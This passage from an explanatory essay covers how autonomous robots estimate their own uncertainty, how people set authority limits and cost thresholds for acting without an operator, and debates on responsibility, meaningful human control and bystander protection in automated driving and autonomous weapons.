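The ranking of the answers stays the same, so the network makes as many mistakes as before. But a robot that must stop when the network's confidence is below 90 percent will now stop in this case.

Calibration describes a group of answers, and developers measure it under particular conditions. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues blurred and distorted images by increasing amounts and found that networks that were well calibrated on clean images became badly calibrated on the altered ones. A robot may therefore be most overconfident outside its operating conditions, where accurate confidence estimates matter most.

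In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Zollo and Zemel studied calibration in robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Averaging a model's confidence over several rephrasings of the same instruction consistently improved its calibration. Confidence was often most reliable after the robot had made some progress on its task. That is useful for a robot arm that can stop halfway, but a vehicle about to go under the ice needs a reliable estimate before it starts.

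### Noticing the unfamiliar

A program can also check whether its input resembles the data it learned from. A typical detector converts each camera image into a list of numbers that describe its content, measures how far that list is from those of the most similar training images, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Developers can set the threshold so that, for example, only 1 percent of familiar images raise an alarm. That rate holds as long as the robot stays in familiar conditions, but at ten images a second it means a false alarm every ten seconds on average. They might require several alarms in a row, but successive images are so alike that one false alarm is often followed by another.

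No comparable limit exists for missed alarms, since nobody can collect a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. The method can detect an unfamiliar situation only if it looks different in the features being measured. A delivery robot whose map shows a closed footbridge as open may see an ordinary street until it reaches the barrier. A new advertisement on a bus, however, can trigger an alarm because it is unfamiliar, even though it is harmless. As with the Patriot's alarms, the share of alarms that matter also depends on how common real trouble is.

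Robot developers can instead watch for unfamiliar behaviour over time. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained detectors for robot arms using only successful runs. Each detector tracked the arm's inputs and movements during a task and raised an alarm when they differed too much from those of the successful runs. In simulation and on real robots, including under conditions that differed from the training data, their best detectors found failures more accurately and sooner than earlier methods. Training only on successful runs is a great advantage because developers can't list every way a task may go wrong. However, the robot may also stop when it is succeeding in a way that the training runs didn't include.

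### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives the robot a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. Developers start with *n* examples whose right answers they know, and give each a score *s*, which is high when the program had little confidence in the right answer. To allow an error rate *α*, they sort the scores and take the one in position

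*k* = (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1)

rounded up. With 99 examples and an error rate of 10 percent, this is the 90th smallest score. In a new situation, the robot keeps every answer whose score is no higher than that.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore falls in one of the first 90 at least 90 percent of the time, and whenever it does, the set contains the right answer. This guarantee holds even if the program is poor, though a poor program will produce large sets. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new examples carries no information. A change in the weather or a new city violates this assumption.

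Ren and colleagues used the method in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). A language model proposed several actions, and the method narrowed them to a set. If only one action remained, the robot took it. Otherwise, it asked a human. A robot without an operator would need a fallback for the cases where this one asked a human.

But the guarantee is an average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks for help. Suppose the set contains the right answer in 90 of 100 cases, and in 50 of the 100 it contains a single answer, so the robot acts alone. If all ten errors are among those 50, the robot is right in only 80 percent of them. The rate can also vary with conditions. If the set contains the right answer 95 percent of the time on ordinary days but only 45 percent on the one day in ten with heavy rain, the average is still 90 percent. Developers can calibrate separately for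 rain, or for cases with a single answer, if they have enough examples of each.

In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a related method of detecting robot failures on tasks the detector had not seen in training. The detector estimated the chance of failure from the internal numbers of a vision-language-action model, and they set its alarm threshold by conformal prediction. It did better than the alternatives on the new tasks, in simulation and on real robots. These experiments are encouraging evidence that signs of failure carry over between tasks, but a threshold calibrated on known tasks has no formal guarantee on new ones.

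Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a way to cope with changing conditions in 2021. After each prediction, the program adjusts its error setting:

*α*<sub>next</sub> = *α*<sub>now</sub> + *γ*(*α*<sub>target</sub> − *e*)

Here *e* is 1 if the right answer was missing from the set and 0 otherwise, and *γ* controls the size of the adjustment. An error lowers the setting, which makes the next set larger. In the long run, the share of errors approaches the target however conditions change.

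The program needs feedback on whether each prediction was right. A car that predicts where a cyclist will be in one second can check the prediction a second later, so it can adjust many times on a single street. A vehicle under the ice may not get feedback on whether a route was safe until it has followed it, and a Mars lander releases its parachute only once, so it can't use the result to adjust a later release.

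## What limits to set on decisions made without an operator

Even a robot with a well-measured failure rate will sometimes be wrong when it is alone. People therefore have to decide beforehand what it may do in that state. An authority limit is a bound of this sort, and designers, commanders and regulators can choose from eight kinds:

| Limit | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Which actions the robot may choose from | Auto GCAS may only roll level and pull up |
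| Area | Where it may act | A robotaxi must stay off freeways |
| Duration | How long it may continue without contact | A jammed drone must end its attack after 20 seconds |
| Force or speed | How much harm one action can do | A warehouse cart may not exceed walking pace |
| Repetition | How often it may act on the same evidence | The redesigned MCAS may activate only once each time the angle becomes too high |
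| Required confidence | How sure the program must be before it acts | A robot arm stops when its confidence falls below 90 percent |
| Reversibility | Whether people can undo the action later | A guard robot may lock a gate but not shoot |
| Record and report | What people learn afterwards | A robotaxi must store its video and send it to the regulator after a crash |

A robot can follow a limit only if it can detect when the limit applies. A time limit requires only a clock, but "stop if civilians are near" requires image recognition. The same program may handle both image recognition and target selection, so one error could cause the robot to choose the wrong target and also fail to stop.

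Limits also determine what a robot leaves undone. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a hypothetical uncrewed military vessel that could help a stranded boat only by revealing its own position. If nobody has listed rescue as a permitted action, the vessel will sail on, and Devitt holds the commander responsible for that omission too.

Germany put several of these limits into law in July 2021. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, explain that a car may drive itself only in a specified operating area and must detect when it reaches its technical limits. It must then turn on its hazard lights and stop "in the safest possible place" for passengers, other road users and third parties. This is stricter than the industry definition that Koopman criticised. But the car still has to judge which place is safest, and Cruise's software chose to pull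 over to the kerb while a woman was under the car.

### A threshold for acting

Designers can derive the required confidence from the costs of the two possible errors. Suppose a robot perceives a danger, and *p* is the chance that the danger is false. If the robot acts, it risks a false alarm, with an average cost of *p* × *C*<sub>false</sub>. If it doesn't act, it risks a missed alarm, at an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>miss</sub>. Acting is better when the first cost is smaller than the second, which means

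*p* < *C*<sub>miss</sub>/(*C*<sub>miss</sub> + *C*<sub>false</sub>)

The earlier calculations for the Cruise car and the Patriot battery compared costs in the same way.

If, for illustration, hitting a person counts as 100 units of harm and an unnecessary emergency stop counts as 1, a car should brake unless the probability of a false alarm is above 100/101. It should therefore brake even when the alarm is 99 percent likely to be false. Out of 100 such alarms, the 99 needless stops would cause 99 units of harm in total, while ignoring the one real danger would cause 100.

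For an armed robot that guards a depot, holding fire against a real intruder might do 1 unit of harm, say in stolen equipment, and killing an innocent person 100. The threshold then falls to 1/101, so the robot may shoot only if the chance of a mistake is below about 1 percent. It shouldn't shoot at a shape that is 95 percent likely to be an intruder, because the chance of a mistake is 5 percent, even though a car should brake for a shape that is 95 percent likely to be a shadow.

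Some of the other limits change these costs. If the guard robot can only lock a gate, the cost of a false alarm might fall from 100 to 0.5, which raises the threshold to 67 percent. Designers who restrict a robot to mild or reversible actions can therefore let it act on weaker evidence. They can also let it wait for more evidence, which the formula doesn't include as an option.

### Who sets the costs

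If the army that owns the depot raises the weight it gives to missing an intruder from 1 to 10, the threshold rises to 10/110. The robot may then shoot when the chance of killing an innocent person is as high as 1 in 11, even though its recognition software hasn't changed.

The army loses equipment when the robot misses an intruder, but someone else dies when it shoots by mistake. At Uber, the reverse was true. A false alarm would have jolted the engineers' own test car, but the car killed a pedestrian when its system missed the danger. In both cases, the people who decided how much weight to give each kind of error had a reason to give too little to harm that fell on others. Someone who answers both to them and to the people at risk should set those weights, or at least approve them, and publish them unless secrecy is essential.

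Many people object to including deaths in such a calculation. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law in 2006 that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects for saving others. The formula, though, usually deals with doubt about whether a danger exists. A driver who brakes hard for what may be a child already accepts a small risk to the people in the car behind.

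Trading one risk for another is easiest to defend when the same people face both. Most people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers, so they benefit from cars that brake readily, even though they put up with some needless stops. A villager who lives beside the depot gains nothing from the guard robot, so she has no reason to accept being shot by mistake, however the harms of the two errors are weighed. The formula is therefore not enough by itself to justify lethal force, though it can still be used to rule out a shot.

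### When the estimate is wrong

The formula also needs a reliable estimate of *p*. Devitt describes a ground robot that reports 95 percent confidence that it sees an enemy truck. That figure measures how well the image fits what the program learned, but the object may be a cardboard cut-out that the enemy put there to fool the robot. Even if the figure is right, *p* is 5 percent, five times the guard robot's limit.

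Errors in *p*, the estimated probability that a danger is not real, matter much more for the guard robot's decision to shoot than for the car's emergency stop. If the car estimates 50 percent and the true figure is 80 percent, it should brake either way. If the guard robot estimates 0.5 percent and the true figure is 5 percent, its estimate favors shooting, but the true average loss is 5 from shooting and only 0.95 from holding fire.

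By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 independent alarms, none of them false, to show with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below 1/101. The alarms would also have to resemble those on the mission. If an enemy learns what the robot shoots at, they can send something else that looks the same, and the test results would no longer apply.

### How much precaution

A cautious designer would use the upper bound on *p* instead of the best estimate. The precautionary principle extends this caution to whole technologies. People often invoke it for serious but uncertain risks, as Rathenau Instituut's *The precautionary principle and clinical decision support systems in healthcare* explains. A strong form forbids a technology until its supporters show that it is safe.

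The Italian philosopher Roberto Cordeschi argued that the autonomy of fully automatic military robots, together with the question of their reliability, leads to difficulties and paradoxes. Even a strong precautionary principle, he argued, has trouble resolving them. One reason is that a ban can also put people at risk. Forbidding Patriot to fire automatically protects friendly pilots, but it may leave a barracks undefended against several missiles at once. Nobody can prove that either allowing or forbidding automatic fire is safe, so a principle that forbids any policy not proven free of deadly risk would forbid both.

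Zuddas, in *Pregiudizi digitali e principio di precauzione*, applies the precautionary principle to machine learning by asking when not to use the technology and, where its use is acceptable, what limits to set. This is more useful than applying the principle as a simple yes or no. According to the OECD's *The PP and innovation*, critics say the principle can paralyse decisions, especially when officials use it that way. For a robot, Zuddas's approach could mean starting with slow, reversible actions in a small area and loosening the limits as evidence accumulates.

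Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons can answer that limits also loosen without evidence, as when the Pentagon dropped its rule on lost links in a routine revision. This risk is a good reason for strict limits where mistakes are lethal and an enemy can change the conditions. Nobody can show that *p* stays below 1 percent for the guard robot, so the threshold, like the strong principle, implies that the robot shouldn't shoot by itself.

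### Machines that may follow rules better

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that leaving humans in charge of lethal force also gets people killed. Soldiers sometimes shoot out of fear, anger or revenge, and under stress they tend to see what they expect. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has more evidence.

In a 2007 report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, Arkin proposed programming the laws of war and the rules of engagement into the robot as constraints. A component he called the ethical governor would check each lethal action the robot proposed and block any that violated these constraints. The governor resembles a run-time monitor whose fallback is to hold fire.

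A rule against shooting civilians works only as reliably as the program that recognises them. Even with no emotions to distort its judgment, a robot that mistakes a farmer's rake for a rifle will check its rules, find no violation and kill him. Gros, Tessier and Pichevin write in *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots* that no set of rules written in advance will handle every situation, mostly because such rules leave out the context of each mission.

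Arkin replies that soldiers make these mistakes too, so a robot only has to do better than they do. That standard is fair, but applying it requires error rates for soldiers and robots in the same conditions, because a robot that does better in an empty desert may do worse in a village. Average error rates also don't show whether errors tend to happen together. A frightened soldier may misjudge one farmer, but a thousand robots running the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day.

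### The responsibility gap

Even if robots killed fewer people by mistake, someone would still have to answer for those deaths. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control, but a machine that keeps learning may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could predict.

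In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that using truly autonomous weapons is wrong because a just war requires someone who can answer for each death. He thinks the programmer, the commander and the machine all fail this requirement. The programmer couldn't foresee what the weapon would choose, the commander couldn't control it, and nobody can punish the machine because it can't suffer.

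Gros and colleagues reply that punishment is mainly a way to change behaviour, and that engineers can change a robot's behaviour by replacing the faulty part or program. They would hold the nearest person in the chain of command who authorised the robot responsible for what it does. The victims' families could then sue that person, but repairing the robot doesn't give them a person who did wrong. It may also be unfair to hold the commander responsible.

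*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest the machine when that person takes the blame for failures of the wider system. Uber's operator partly fits this description. She pleaded guilty while the company faced no charges, but she was looking away from the road.

The same paper reports Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's distinction between four kinds of responsibility gap. In a culpability gap, nobody can be blamed for the harm. In a moral accountability gap or a public accountability gap, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody was in a position to prevent it. A duty to keep records helps people explain harm, but preventing it requires naming, before the robot sets out, someone with the time and authority to change the robot's limits.

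*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes up the view that the real task is to close a "control gap" by building systems whose risk is morally acceptable, rather than to find someone to blame. For a robot that will act alone, preventing harm should come first. But a company that expects no blame has less reason to spend money on reducing the risk, so the two tasks are hard to separate.

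### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions that a system must meet to avoid a gap in responsibility. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons for acting or not acting. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and that others may hold them responsible.

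A test of tracking has to check what the system would do if the facts were different, because a system can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. If children were at the target, a weapon that passes the test would detect them and stop, which a jammed drone that only follows the shape of a truck can't do.

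Designers can sometimes meet the condition by limiting the area where a robot operates instead of improving its software. For example, a vehicle that can't safely handle pedestrians and cyclists can use a separate lane where it never meets them.

Tracing fails if the people who understand the weapon are not the people who accept responsibility for its use. For example, programmers may know its weaknesses but consider its use the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The Patriot missile system came close to this in 2003, because the crews' training didn't cover errors that tests had already revealed.

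Engineers have complained that the two conditions are hard to design for. *Meaningful human control* (2021) points out that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system would need to meet them. The account also doesn't settle whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions.

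They argue that control is necessary for good conduct but doesn't guarantee it, and that how responsive a robot must be depends on the setting. A robot in a hospital, for instance, should respond more to a person's distress than one in a shop. Because it is hard to test whether a robot is "responsive to moral reasons", limits on its authority help by adding some specific requirements that are easier to test, such as a time limit on a jammed drone.

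### Deciding in advance

It is unclear whether meaningful control requires a human decision at the moment of action. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that a human must make a "near-time decision" for each attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks that proper planning before launch, such as NATO's targeting procedure, can be enough.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree with Roorda. They accept that an earlier choice can make someone responsible for an outcome they could not control at the time, as when a drunk driver crashes. But they doubt that today's commanders understand autonomous weapons well enough to take on this kind of responsibility.

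Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want once they can no longer decide. A commander would work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers and engineers. The simulation would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that people could follow each decision. The directive would then list the authorised missions and conditions, the risks the commander accepts, who is responsible for what, and the records the system must keep.

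A commander with weeks to plan and expert advice may well decide better than a crew with ten seconds. But Devitt concedes that medical directives often fail, because patients' conditions change quickly and real situations rarely match the ones they discussed. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to the functions they can plan for. A harder problem with comparing commanders to patients is that a commander's directive may affect strangers who are in the way, whereas a patient's applies to their own body.

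Authorising a robot's actions in advance also differs from judging a single case on the spot, because it means adopting a rule for many cases, including those in which the rule will be wrong. If a rule will trigger 10,000 emergency actions and one in 1,000 will injure somebody needlessly (illustrative figures), the person who authorises it knows from the start to expect about ten victims, but not who they will be. That person can't plead surprise, as a driver who injures someone in a panic can, but may still have good reason to adopt the rule if the alternative would injure a hundred.

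The two choices are nearly morally equivalent when the facts that justified the authorisation can't change before the robot acts, or when the robot can detect the change and stop. Auto GCAS nearly meets the first condition because the terrain won't change in the second before it acts. A drone that loses its link above a busy street meets neither condition, because the scene below can change before it acts and it can't detect the change and stop.

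### Crashes that nobody can avoid

The best-known case of deciding in advance what a robot should do is a car that can't avoid hitting someone. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport minister appointed, wrote 20 rules for automated driving. Under these rules, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. It must never choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, gives human dignity as the reason in an interview published by his university, TUM, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*.

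The commission also says that nobody can program a decision between one human life and another so that it is "ethically unquestionable". Under German law, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several people has acted unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. A court decides culpability afterwards, from the circumstances of the case. Programmers would have to turn such a judgment into a general rule in advance, and they can't claim the excuse of an emergency.

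Even a program that only brakes in its lane settles who will be hit, but it doesn't compare people and select a victim. The commission also wants designers to prevent the dilemma by limiting where the car may drive and making it drive defensively. Slowing down earlier would have helped the Cruise robotaxi far more than a rule for choosing whom to hit.

The commission is less clear about the number of victims. It forbids offsetting victims against one another, but also says that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". One way to reconcile these positions is to consider each person's risk before anyone knows where they will be in the crash. Suppose five people will be in the car's path and one will be beside it, and all six are equally likely to be the one beside it. A rule that the car must spare the five and hit the one cuts each person's risk of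 death from 5/6 to 1/6, so all six have a reason to accept it.

But people's positions on a road aren't random. Someone who always walks alone on the pavement would far more often be the one sacrificed to save a group. Germany's 2021 law forbids weighing personal characteristics, but it doesn't settle whether a car may weigh the number of people at risk, or whether breaking traffic rules, such as by jaywalking, counts as a personal characteristic. Kriebitz and colleagues want public authorities, not car companies, to decide these questions.

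### What bystanders are owed

The commission says that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) explains that such people may not know about the risk and may never have chosen to take it. A car therefore shouldn't swerve into people on the pavement to save its passengers, even if the passengers outnumber them.

Under the commission's rules, the state may license automated cars only if they promise to do less harm than human drivers. But total harm can fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 5 occupants and 45 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by half, but five more pedestrians would die each year. Regulators should therefore count harm to bystanders separately and require that their risk doesn't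 rise. The commission's demand that cars pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users supports this.

Since nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent, the closest substitute is a public rule that pedestrians can read, dispute and vote to change. The commission wants programming guidance for these cars to be made public and reviewed by an independent body.

Bystanders who are hurt are also owed an explanation and compensation. Requiring a company to record data does little good unless someone outside the company can get it, as Cruise's silence about its car dragging a pedestrian showed. An injured pedestrian can rarely prove a fault in the software. Strict liability would remove that obstacle, because the company would have to pay for harm its product caused even without proof of fault.

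The villager who lives beside the army's depot never had a vote on the army's rules, so in war even that substitute for consent is missing. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof for "war torts", which would make states liable for harm by autonomous weapons when no individual had the intent that a crime requires. If the robot at the depot killed the villager, her family might then receive compensation, but only the limits the army set before leaving the robot there could have protected her.
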